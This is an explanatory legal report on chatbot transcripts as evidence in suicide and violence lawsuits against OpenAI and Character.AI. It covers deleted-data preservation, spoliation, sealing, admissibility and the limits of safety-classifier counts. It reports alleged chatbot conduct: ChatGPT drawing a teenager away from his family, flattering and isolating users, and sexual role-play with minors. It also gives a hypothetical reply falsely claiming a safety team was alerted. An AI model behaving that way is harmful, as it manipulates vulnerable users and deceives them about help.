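Many of the differences will be harmless. Companies commonly store times in Coordinated Universal Time, so a message sent in California at 11 p.m. appears in their records at 6 or 7 a.m. the next day. An auditor who overlooks the time zone could wrongly report that an evening's messages are missing. A message may have two versions because the user asked for a new reply or corrected a typing error. The auditor's report should list each difference with its likely explanation, and mark those without one as unexplained.

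### The preservation order in the New York Times case

For part of 2025, OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have erased. The New York Times and other news publishers had sued it for using their articles to train its models, and they wanted to look for copied journalism in ChatGPT's replies. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted," as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) recounts.

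The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers who build on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose contracts require OpenAI to store nothing. OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed. EFF, a digital-rights group, also objected, arguing that people who ask a chatbot about their health or money should be able to delete what they wrote.

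OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement recorded in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It also agreed to keep future logs from accounts linked to listed website domains, which has no bearing on self-harm cases.

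The order was about copyright, but it applied to everyone's deleted conversations, including those of people who later died. Whether it saved a particular conversation depends on when the user deleted it. OpenAI says the data it still holds is from April to September 2025. That fits the 30-day rule, since conversations that users deleted after the middle of April could still have been awaiting erasure when Wang ruled.

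Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025. If he had deleted a conversation that day, OpenAI's deadline for erasing it would have been May 11, two days before the order. Any conversations he deleted are therefore probably gone, unless OpenAI kept them for another reason. The order did not affect the conversations his parents found, because he had not deleted them.

The timing is better for the family of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old who died by suicide on June 2, 2025. His father, Cedric Lacey, sued OpenAI that November, alleging that ChatGPT fostered an intense relationship with his son over several weeks and drew him away from other people, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. If Amaurie deleted conversations in the last six weeks of his life, OpenAI should have had copies when his father sued. The same applies to Stein-Erik Soelberg,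 who died in August 2025. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, long after the order lapsed.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it kept the data in a separate system, where a small legal and security team could use it only to meet legal obligations, and that it would not give the data to anyone "at this time." A plaintiff in a self-harm case would need to ask specifically for this data, because an ordinary search of the user's account would miss it. It would also be worth asking exactly what OpenAI set aside, because the order refers to "output log data," and a chatbot's replies would be hard to interpret without the user's messages or photographs. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the copyright case was still active in October 2026. When it ends, OpenAI will no longer have that reason to keep the data, so families should obtain their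 own order rather than rely on the newspaper's.

The 20 million conversations that OpenAI later had to produce in the same case don't fill these gaps, because the sample left out deleted and temporary chats. It also ended in November 2024, only about two months after Adam Raine started using ChatGPT. OpenAI drew the sample at random, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so researchers might use it to estimate how often ChatGPT gives harmful replies to ordinary users. The missing chats would be a problem for that estimate too, because people probably delete embarrassing or distressing conversations more often than others.

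### Rewritten replies

Character.AI has allowed users to edit a Character's responses. Soon after Garcia sued in October 2024, Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that an internal investigation had found that "in a number of instances, the user rewrote the responses" to make them explicit. Ruoti added that Setzer, not the Character, had written the most sexually graphic responses.

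If that is true, it weakens Garcia's allegation that the app had sexual conversations with a child. But Ruoti spoke only about the most graphic sexual replies, not the replies about suicide or the final exchange. No court tested the statement, because the parties settled before trial.

The company could have proved the point fairly easily by producing the text the model generated, the text as Setzer left it, and the time of each change. Users have a simpler check, because Character.AI labeled altered replies "edited", according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), a report on a case two Texas families brought in December 2024. The families' lawyers said none of the conversations they cited had been edited. A reader can verify such a statement in the app, but a cropped screenshot or a retyped excerpt may omit the label.

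Editing also affects replies that the user never touched. The model cannot detect that a person altered an earlier turn, so if a user rewrites a mild reply as an explicit one, the model will tend to continue in the explicit style. The software generates the whole of the next reply, which carries no edit label even though the user's edit helped to produce it.

An analyst should therefore note where the first edit occurs in each conversation. Replies before that point are the best evidence of what the Character did without the user's edits. Later replies are weaker evidence that the chatbot led the conversation, but they still matter, because letting a 14-year-old steer a chatbot into sexual role-play is a company's design choice, and its safeguards should have worked on the altered conversation too. The edits are also evidence about the user, and a defendant will say they show what he wanted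 from the conversation.

Character.AI seems to have recognized the problem. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that the company had restricted teenagers' ability to edit the chatbot's replies, which some had used to get around its content limits. The change came in December 2024, ten months after Setzer died. ChatGPT users have been able to edit their own messages and request new replies, but not rewrite the chatbot's words, so this doubt about authorship hardly arises in Raine.

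### How far missing messages can change a result

Missing messages matter most when someone uses a transcript to calculate a percentage. Suppose a user exchanged 10,000 messages with a chatbot. The company's log shows that total, but the text of 2,000 messages is gone. A reviewer reads the other 8,000 and judges 400 harmful.

Of the 8,000 surviving messages, 400 (5%) are harmful. The share in the whole conversation depends on what the 2,000 missing messages contained. If none of them was harmful, the share is 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. If all of them were, it is 2,400 out of 10,000, or 24%. In general, with *N* messages in total, *m* missing and *h* known to be harmful, the true share lies between *h*/*N* and (*h* + *m*)/*N*. This range is *m*/*N* wide, which here is 20 percentage points, and reading the surviving messages more carefully will not narrow it.

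The 5% figure would be a fair estimate if the 2,000 messages had been lost at random, for example because of a damaged file, but users choose what to delete. A teenager who fears that a parent will look at the phone may delete the darkest conversations, in which case the true share would be above 5%. If the user regularly deleted homework questions instead, the true share would be lower. Both sides can plausibly argue for a different figure, so an expert who reports a single percentage should also give the lowest and highest shares that the missing messages would allow.

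Recovering some of the missing messages narrows the range quickly. Suppose the company finds 1,500 of the 2,000, and 90 of those are harmful. The reviewer now knows of 490 harmful messages and 500 are still missing, so the true share must lie between 4.9% and 9.9%.

An argument about cumulative influence also depends on where the gap falls. Suppose the same 10,000 messages are split into an earlier and a later half of 5,000 each, with 100 known harmful messages in the first half and 300 in the second. If all 2,000 missing messages come from the second half, the harmful share is exactly 2% in the first half and between 6% and 46% in the second, so it rose whatever the missing messages contained. If they all come from the first half, the share there is between 2% and 42%, against exactly 6% in the second half, and it is impossible to tell whether it rose or fell. A plaintiff who claims that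 a chatbot grew steadily worse therefore needs a reasonably complete record of the early weeks, even though the last days look more important.

All of this assumes the total is known. An analyst who has only an export, and no count from the company, can't calculate an upper limit.

### When a loss becomes spoliation

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep, so not every missing conversation qualifies. In American courts, that duty generally begins when the party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files a complaint. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that the duty begins only when a suit is probable or likely, not merely possible. That case concerned school surveillance video that a system had automatically recorded over.

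A letter from a family's lawyer that names the user and demands preservation makes the duty to preserve records hard to deny. Whether a company has that duty earlier is less clear. Plaintiffs might argue that OpenAI should expect a lawsuit whenever its safety classifier flags a user as suicidal, but a court would probably hesitate to agree. A service with hundreds of millions of users flags many people who never sue, and the company would have to keep their most private conversations against their wishes. Plaintiffs would have a stronger case if OpenAI had flagged the user and also learned of the user's death.

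The date of the letter matters because of the 30-day schedule. The Raines got into their son's phone about a week after he died. A letter sent that day would have reached OpenAI about three weeks before it was due to erase anything he deleted on his last day. The Habibs heard nothing from investigators for three months, by which time the schedule would have erased every conversation their son had deleted. A company does not commit spoliation by erasing data on schedule before it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

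The duty to preserve evidence also applies to plaintiffs. A family that plans to sue must keep the phone and the account as they are, and a surviving user who deletes embarrassing conversations after hiring a lawyer risks a penalty. Someone who deleted messages before their death, with no lawsuit in mind, had no such duty.

In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies only if a party with a duty to preserve the evidence failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and only if the evidence can't be restored or replaced from another source, so an export of the chat or a relative's screenshots may end the dispute. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as allowing evidence about the missing messages. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost material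 was unfavorable to the party at fault, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against that party only after a finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Plaintiffs would struggle to prove that intent if a program erased a conversation because the user had pressed a delete button. Proof would be easier if the company had received a letter asking it to preserve the conversation and still let the program run.

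The October 2025 agreement in the New York Times case expressly left in place OpenAI's Rule 37(e) obligations, which it owes to its opponents in that case. Raine, Lacey and the other coordinated suits are in state court, where California's rules apply.

California judges can impose fines, treat a disputed fact as proven, exclude evidence or end the case. Jurors may also draw an unfavorable conclusion if they find that a party willfully suppressed evidence. State law generally protects a party that lost electronic data through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems, but this protection does not remove the duty to preserve evidence. In *Victor Valley*, the appeals court held that the protection no longer applies once a suit is reasonably foreseeable. At that point, a company has to switch off automatic deletion for the user concerned. A family cannot bring a separate claim for damages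 over the destruction itself, because the California Supreme Court, in *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), ruled out such claims between parties to a lawsuit.

### Preserving a dead child's data in Britain

American law leaves it to the family to act before the data expires, but Britain has begun to give that job to public officials, at least when a child dies. Since September 30, 2025, Ofcom has had to issue a Data Preservation Notice when a coroner supplies certain information about a child's death, according to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025). The notice requires an online service to keep data about the child's activity, initially for one year. Speed matters partly because some platforms automatically delete the data of inactive accounts, as Ofcom's *Preserving information about a child's online activity following a coroner's request* (2025) notes.

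That system works only if the coroner thinks to ask. Parliament addressed this weakness in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* with a measure known as Jools' Law, named after Julian "Jools" Sweeney, who died in April 2022 aged 14. In England and Wales, a senior coroner will have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless the death needs no investigation or the child's internet use is clearly irrelevant. The notification will trigger a preservation notice. The first retention period in England and Wales falls from a year to six months, but the coroner can ask to extend it. The main duty was not yet in force in late August 2026.

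Sweeney's case shows what can happen without such a duty. A police officer asked TikTok for his data, but the company refused without a court order. She could not get one because she was not investigating a serious enough crime. The inquest hearing lasted less than half an hour. Sweeney's mother, Ellen Roome, kept investigating, and in July 2026 the High Court ordered a fresh inquest, partly because the first had not looked closely enough at his social media use. TikTok had kept some of the data, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026). The barristers' chambers also warns that coroners will find it hard to identify the right accounts straight after a death, since a child may have several on the same service.

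Five working days would fit within ChatGPT's 30-day schedule, but it is doubtful whether these notices cover ChatGPT. They apply to services regulated by the Online Safety Act 2023, mainly those where users encounter each other's content and those that search the web. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote in February 2026, in *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, that standalone chatbots "do not fall neatly within this definition." Ofcom took a somewhat broader view in November 2024, saying that the Act covers services where users create chatbots and share them with others, and that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. On that reading, Character.AI is probably covered, because its users publish Characters for one another. ChatGPT's position would depend on its search function, so a coroner who wanted a private conversation about suicide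 could expect a dispute over whether the Act applies.

The 2026 Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulation. The power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist priority offenses, which include encouraging suicide. It also lets ministers apply Ofcom's information-gathering powers to chatbots, which could make them subject to preservation notices. Such regulations might still not cover conversations that isolated a child or worsened someone's depression without breaking the criminal law. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by December 31, 2026, unless it has put forward draft regulations before then.

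For now, a British family is less likely than an American one to be able to recover some deleted chats. Under its agreement with the newspapers, OpenAI no longer has to keep the deleted conversations it had preserved from the United Kingdom. A chat that a British teenager deleted in the summer of 2025 is therefore probably gone, while one deleted at the same time by a teenager in Georgia or California may still exist.

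## Presenting transcripts in court: excerpts, sealing and admissibility

A family with a reasonably complete set of conversations still has to decide how much of it to show the court. Anything the lawyers quote in a complaint normally becomes public when they file it. If the case reaches trial, the judge applies the rules of evidence to decide which messages the jury may read, and for what purpose.

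### The dispute over excerpts in Raine

The Raines' complaint of August 2025 and the later *First Amended Complaint* both quoted passages from their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. In one reply about Adam's brother, ChatGPT wrote that "he's only met the version of you you let him see." The family's lawyers use such passages to argue that the chatbot drew Adam away from his relatives.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a statement OpenAI dated the same day, described the quotations as "selective portions of his chats that require more context." Some of that context is in its answer. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI recounts that, by Adam's own account in the chats, he turned to others again and again in the days and weeks before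 he died, including "trusted persons in his life." OpenAI limited the sensitive material it cited publicly and gave the court the transcripts themselves under seal, which keeps them out of the public record.

OpenAI's account of the context is also selective, and the public can't check it while the transcripts are sealed. For example, the company counts more than 100 replies urging Adam to seek help, but that count doesn't show whether they came when he was in most danger, or what ChatGPT wrote next.

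On December 17, 2025, OpenAI added that the Raines had "elected to keep only a select portion" of the transcripts under seal, and that it would follow the court's decision. This company account of the family's position is the latest public statement on the matter, and no ruling has been reported. The public can read what the two complaints quote, what OpenAI quoted in its answer, and what the parents have since described, but there is no sign that the full transcripts have entered the public file.

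### Excerpts, publication or sealing

A complaint has to rely on excerpts because its purpose is to state the facts that support a claim, and attaching seven months of homework questions would burden the judge. Excerpts also expose less of a dead teenager's private life. But lawyers choose them to help win the case, so the excerpts are poor evidence of what the conversations were typically like.

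Full publication would let outsiders check both sides' choices. Researchers could count how often ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in someone, and other parents could see what such conversations look like before a crisis. Courts in the United States also presume that their records are open. Concord Music (2025), a music publisher suing Anthropic, described the federal standard for California in a brief opposing Anthropic's request to seal a filing. Under that standard, there is "a strong presumption in favor of access," and the party that wants secrecy must overcome it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, has held that a litigant's embarrassment is not enough to justify sealing.

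California's state courts apply a similar test. Under the California Rules of Court, a judge may seal a record only after finding that an overriding interest outweighs public access, that public access would probably harm that interest, that the sealing is narrow, and that nothing less restrictive would work. The parties' agreement is not enough, so the judge in Raine has to make these findings even for the portion that the family and OpenAI both want sealed.

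Privacy is the most obvious interest, though in American law a person's own right to sue for invasion of privacy generally ends at death. Relatives have privacy interests of their own. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the US Supreme Court recognized a family's interest in keeping death-scene photographs from public release, and in *Catsouras v. Department of California Highway Patrol* (2010), a California appeals court let a family sue over leaked photographs of their daughter's body. Unlike a photograph, a transcript may contain complaints about the relatives who now decide what to keep private. It may also name friends, siblings or a teacher who never agreed to be part of a lawsuit.

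Courts have been less receptive when the company raises privacy on its users' behalf. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT logs, Judge Sidney Stein reasoned that users, unlike people whose calls were wiretapped, had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. But he was deciding whether OpenAI had to give anonymous logs to its opponents under a confidentiality order. Publishing a named teenager's last conversations intrudes far more on privacy.

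A better reason for sealing some passages is the risk to readers. A transcript may contain information about methods, and research on news coverage has linked detailed reports of suicides to further deaths. That risk is a reason to remove the dangerous details, but not every message around them. A sensible public version would replace each removed passage with a note of its length, its date and the reason for the cut. Readers would then know how much was missing and where, and an expert under a confidentiality order could check that the cuts hadn't made the conversation misleading.

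A Georgia court has opened sealed records in another suit against OpenAI, a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A law clinic at New York University asked for the records, and the judge found no showing that harm to anyone's privacy "clearly outweighs the public interest" (Cason, 2025). Neither side objected to the request, so the order gives little guidance for a case in which a grieving family argues for secrecy.

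### The Tumbler Ridge order

The most detailed reported ruling on sealing ChatGPT conversations comes from lawsuits over violence against others, not self-harm. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

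Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the British Columbia government sued OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging negligence. OpenAI had banned the account of the shooter, Van Rootselaar, in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another. OpenAI and Sam Altman asked the court to keep all her chat logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that the defendants had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the history of public access to court records and the policies favoring disclosure. She wrote that a "blanket" request was "particularly inappropriate" because press coverage had already revealed many of the conversations. *Mother Jones* had published two articles about them that fall.

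OpenAI had raised three further objections:

- The first was the Canadian police investigation. Corley noted that the police had not asked for sealing.
- The company also invoked British Columbia's privacy law. She called this a "vague reference" and pointed out that the motions had been pending for more than a month without any person or body from the province asserting a privacy interest. The provincial government actually opposed sealing.
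- OpenAI's last argument relied on the Stored Communications Act. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The plaintiffs wanted some redactions, but Corley allowed them only for conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. She gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrowly tailored proposal for filing those conversations under seal, and ordered the rest released on December 8. She rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She reasoned that a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

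Families can cite Corley's finding on the Stored Communications Act as precedent, but its value is limited. She decided that OpenAI had not proved its point, so the company can try again with a better argument. Her order also does not bind the California state judge in charge of Raine, because she is a federal trial judge. Still, the order makes it harder for OpenAI to tell a dead user's parents that the Act obviously forbids disclosure.

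Her approach to redaction would work well in self-harm cases. Information about methods could stay sealed for the same reason as advice on weapons, while replies that flattered or isolated the user would become public because the lawsuit is about them. The privacy argument may be stronger in Raine, where the parents are in court and can explain what they want to protect. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI was asserting other people's privacy, and none of those people had come forward to support the claim.

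### Proving that a message is genuine

A transcript that has been made public may still be inadmissible at trial. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply to the Tumbler Ridge suits and to the federal case brought by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, while California's Evidence Code applies to Raine and the other coordinated cases. The two sets of rules mostly agree, as the table shows.

| Question for the judge | Federal rules | California Evidence Code |
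|---|---|---|
| Is the record what the party says it is? | 901, 902 | 1400, 1401, 1552 |
| Is it hearsay, and does an exception apply? | 801 to 807 | 1200, 1227, 1250 to 1252 |
| Should the jury see more of the conversation? | 106 | 356 |
| Would it be unfairly prejudicial? | 403 | 352 |
| May an expert interpret it? | 702, 703 | 801 to 803 |
| May a summary stand in for a very long record? | 1006 | 1523 |

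The example messages that follow are invented.

Suppose a father offers as evidence a screenshot of a ChatGPT reply to his son that reads, "I'm the one who really listens to you." Authentication means showing that the record is what he says it is. He needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that ChatGPT sent his son that reply. His testimony that he found it on the boy's phone may be enough, especially if the conversation mentions things few other people knew. The federal rules also let a qualified person certify electronic records in writing, so a company engineer may not have to testify in court. California courts presume that a printout accurately represents the data in the computer, unless the other side produces evidence that it doesn't.

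OpenAI submitted the Raine transcripts to the court itself, so it is unlikely to argue that they are fake. Character.AI transcripts are harder to authenticate because users could rewrite the chatbot's replies. A screenshot of a rewritten reply accurately shows what was on the screen but not what the chatbot wrote, so the judge needs to know which of the two the lawyer is offering it to prove.

A lawyer can't defeat a transcript just by pointing out that anyone can type a false conversation. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules has prepared a possible Rule 901(c) that would treat AI fakes the same way. The objecting party would first have to produce evidence of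 fabrication, and only then would the other side have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the usual one.

The committee has not proposed adopting the draft, mainly because few courts have faced the problem. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The draft concerns fabricated evidence, not accurate records of ChatGPT replies, although those replies are also AI-generated.

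### Why most chatbot replies are not hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. A plaintiff would offer a chatbot reply such as "Your friends don't understand you the way I do" to show that the chatbot sent it and the user read it. The plaintiff would not be trying to prove that the friends misunderstood the user, so the reply would not be hearsay even if a person had written it.

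The hearsay rule may also not apply to a chatbot's output because federal law defines the maker of a hearsay statement as a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a location marker generated automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay. The California Supreme Court ruled similarly on images and data from a red-light camera in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014). *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the federal committee's chair, says the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It compares the problem to an expert's unreliable opinion instead.

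Unlike a camera, a chatbot writes sentences that make claims. If it told a user, "I've alerted a member of our safety team," the plaintiff could offer the reply as a false reassurance without any hearsay problem. The reply would be much weaker evidence that OpenAI's staff knew about the danger, because chatbots can invent such claims. The company's internal records would be far better evidence of that. A lawyer might also argue that the reply is the company's own statement, which the hearsay rule does not exclude when offered against the company, but no reported ruling in these cases addresses that argument.

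A user's messages can be hearsay because the user is a person. Both sets of rules have an exception for statements about a person's state of mind at the time. If a boy wrote, "I can't talk to anyone at home," the exception would let his parents use the message to show that he felt alone, but it would not let a defendant use it to prove that his parents refused to listen.

In California, however, section 1227 of the Evidence Code lifts the hearsay bar on a dead person's statements when a party offers them against the plaintiff in a wrongful death suit. OpenAI could therefore use Adam Raine's messages about his earlier suicidal thoughts, or about people who he said had not helped him, as evidence of those facts. His parents could not rely on section 1227 to use other messages in the same way. The federal rules have no such exception, and their state-of-mind exception does not normally cover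 a person's memory of past events, so the same message might prove more in a California state court than in a federal one.

The statement may be false even if it is admitted. A depressed teenager may misremember his past, exaggerate, or tell a chatbot what he thinks will get a response. If the boy was playing a character when he wrote that he had no family, the message may be evidence of his mood but not of his family circumstances. California's state-of-mind exceptions exclude statements made in circumstances that suggest they are untrustworthy, and role-play would be a good reason to apply that limit.

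### Bringing in the rest of the conversation

A jury can't interpret a chatbot's reply without the message before it. In a case about a teenager's death, "You don't have to tell them tonight" sounds sinister. It would be ordinary advice if the user had just asked whether to tell his parents about a failed math test, but it could be among the most damaging messages in the record if he had asked whether to tell them he was suicidal.

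Federal Rule 106 lets the opposing party require the introduction of any other statement that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time." A December 2023 amendment settled that the party may do so over a hearsay objection. The federal committee had recommended changing the rule in 2021, in a report reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025). California's section 356 is broader in one respect, because when one side introduces part of a conversation, the other may inquire into "the whole on the same subject."

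These rules address part of OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation. If the Raines' lawyers showed the jury an exchange about suicide, OpenAI could use section 356 to introduce replies on the same subject that urged Adam to seek help. But the rule would not justify showing the jury every geometry question he asked. The parties might also disagree about whether seven months of chats count as one conversation or hundreds. ChatGPT divides chats into separate threads, but its saved memory can connect them, so admitting only one thread would sometimes leave out the explanation for a reply.

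An excerpt can be put in context without presenting the whole transcript. A hotline number in one reply could change the meaning of the next, but one given four months earlier probably would not, although OpenAI could still offer it as part of its own case. Thousands of messages may also be too many for a jury to read. The federal rules allow an accurate summary of records too large to examine conveniently in court, provided the other side can inspect the originals. California similarly permits testimony about the general result of such records. A count of a user's messages could be presented this way, but a count of "harmful" replies depends on someone's judgment and will usually need an expert to defend it.

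### Unfair prejudice

Under both federal and California law, a judge may exclude even a genuine, relevant message if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Suppose a father sues a chatbot company, and the company wants to show the jury that his son wrote "I hate my dad" after an argument. The message has some bearing on life at home, but plenty of teenagers write such things, and jurors might simply think less of the father. Evidence that hurts a party because it proves something important is not unfairly prejudicial.

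A plaintiff's evidence can raise the same problem. A chatbot's sexual replies might anger a jury when the only claim concerns advice about suicide. But if the plaintiff alleges that the company knowingly exposed a child to sexual role-play, the claim is about those replies. Corley used similar reasoning when she refused to redact the sexual content in Tumbler Ridge, although she was deciding what the public could read, not what a jury could hear.

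Instead of excluding evidence entirely, judges can remove a few words from a message, admit a calmer one that proves the same fact, or tell jurors to consider the message only as evidence of the user's mood. Repetition also matters in a long transcript, since ten similar messages may prove a pattern, while reading out two hundred may only exhaust or upset the jurors.

### What an expert may add

Jurors can understand a chatbot message like "Nobody else gets you like I do" without an expert. A psychologist could still help by explaining how a depressed 16-year-old might respond to reading it every night, and a computer scientist could explain why a model that has written it once tends to write it again. Neither should tell the jury what the company intended, because the words of a reply cannot show that.

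Federal Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. The expert must also have relevant qualifications and help the jury with something it needs to decide. California judges exclude expert opinions based on speculation or unsupported reasoning, following *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). For a new scientific technique, the state also requires proof that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

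A clinician who had read only the excerpts in the complaint would be easy to attack on cross-examination, as would a defense expert who had searched only for messages about crisis hotlines. Both would do better to read all the available messages, or a sample drawn by a stated method, and to write down the criteria for a harmful reply before they start reading. An expert should also disclose any AI system used to sort the messages, because its errors become part of the expert's method.

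### Whether proposed Rule 707 would cover chatbot replies

The federal committee has been working for several years on a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the draft published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated evidence" whenever those tests would cover the same testimony from a witness. The draft exempted the output of basic scientific instruments. It would have kept a party from avoiding scrutiny of a doubtful AI analysis by having a technician print the result.

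Most public commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, according to Furman. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence" literally includes a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, preferred "computer-generated conclusions," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also answered the objection that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert, noting that existing law already allows this.

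In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal but declined to advance it. As Furman explains, the new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to give notice. In June the committee's parent body sent the project back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

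The committee planned to question technology experts at its October meeting, which Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes as a symposium on whether the rule and the deepfake draft are needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The parent committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Even if the work resumes, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

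Neither version should cover a chatbot reply offered only to show what the chatbot said. ChatGPT fits the new draft's definition of artificial intelligence, but the rule would apply only where a human witness giving the same evidence would need to satisfy Rule 702. A father who testifies that ChatGPT told his son "I'm all you need" needs no expertise to report what he read on a screen. He is not claiming that the chatbot was right. The judge would still consider whether the message was genuine, relevant and unfairly prejudicial.

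The draft rule could also matter for other parts of the record. Suppose OpenAI's safety classifier gave a message a 92% probability of concerning self-harm. If the plaintiff offers that score to show what warning the company had, it is an event, like the reply. But if the score is offered to prove that the message did concern self-harm, it works like an expert's opinion, and the draft rule would require proof that the classifier is reliable. The same would be true if a lawyer had a chatbot count the manipulative replies in the transcript, then gave the jury the total without an expert. A new federal rule would not apply in the coordinated California cases, so a state judge would have to handle such a total under California's existing law.

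## Counting warning signs in the Raine transcripts

Both sides in Raine have published totals from the transcripts. The family's lawyers counted mentions of suicide and messages flagged for self-harm, while OpenAI counted the times ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help. Neither side has publicly explained how it counted, and two of the family's sets of figures must measure different things.

### How a safety classifier works

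To build a safety classifier, developers collect many messages, pay people to label each one as self-harm content or not, and adjust the program until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The program then gives each new message a score from 0% to 100% in every category it covers. The score depends on patterns of wording, so "I can't do this anymore" may score about the same whether the writer is suicidal or stuck on an algebra problem.

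The company then chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags any message that scores above it. Suppose a user sends 10,000 messages, of which 200 concern self-harm. With the threshold at 50%, the classifier might flag 150 of those 200, along with 98 harmless messages. If the company lowers the threshold to 20%, the classifier might flag 180 of the 200, along with 392 harmless messages. It would then miss 20 self-harm messages instead of 50, but the share of flags that are correct would fall from 60% to 31%.

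The best threshold depends on what a flag triggers. Showing a hotline number to someone who is writing about a sad novel does little harm, so a company can tolerate many false alarms. It would want far fewer false alarms if a flag led it to call the police. A count of flags is therefore hard to interpret unless the company discloses the threshold and what the flags were meant to trigger.

A single accuracy figure doesn't help much either. In the original complaint, Edelson PC cited OpenAI's documentation for the claim that its Moderation API, a tool that scores text and images, can detect self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy." If two messages in every thousand concern self-harm, a program that never flagged anything would also be 99.8% accurate. A court would need to know both how many dangerous messages the tool misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

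### The 377 flagged messages

The original complaint lists 377 messages flagged for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50%, including 23 above 90%. The other 196, slightly more than half, scored 50% or less. The complaint does not give the threshold for flagging, but it must have been below 50% for at least some messages.

If the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the messages it scores at 70% concern self-harm, then roughly 100 to 263 of the 377 flags were correct. This estimate is probably too low for Adam, because developers usually calibrate a classifier on messages from many users, and an ambiguous sentence is more likely to concern self-harm when the writer has already described suicide attempts.

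According to the complaint, the Moderation API also scored the last photograph Adam sent, in his final exchange with ChatGPT, at 0% for self-harm, although it showed his preparations for suicide. The Raines argue that OpenAI's system had months of context by then and had correctly recognized injuries in photographs he sent in March and early April. But a classifier that scores each item separately cannot use that context, so it can miss the significance of an object that looks harmless in one photograph but may alarm anyone who has read the previous week's messages.

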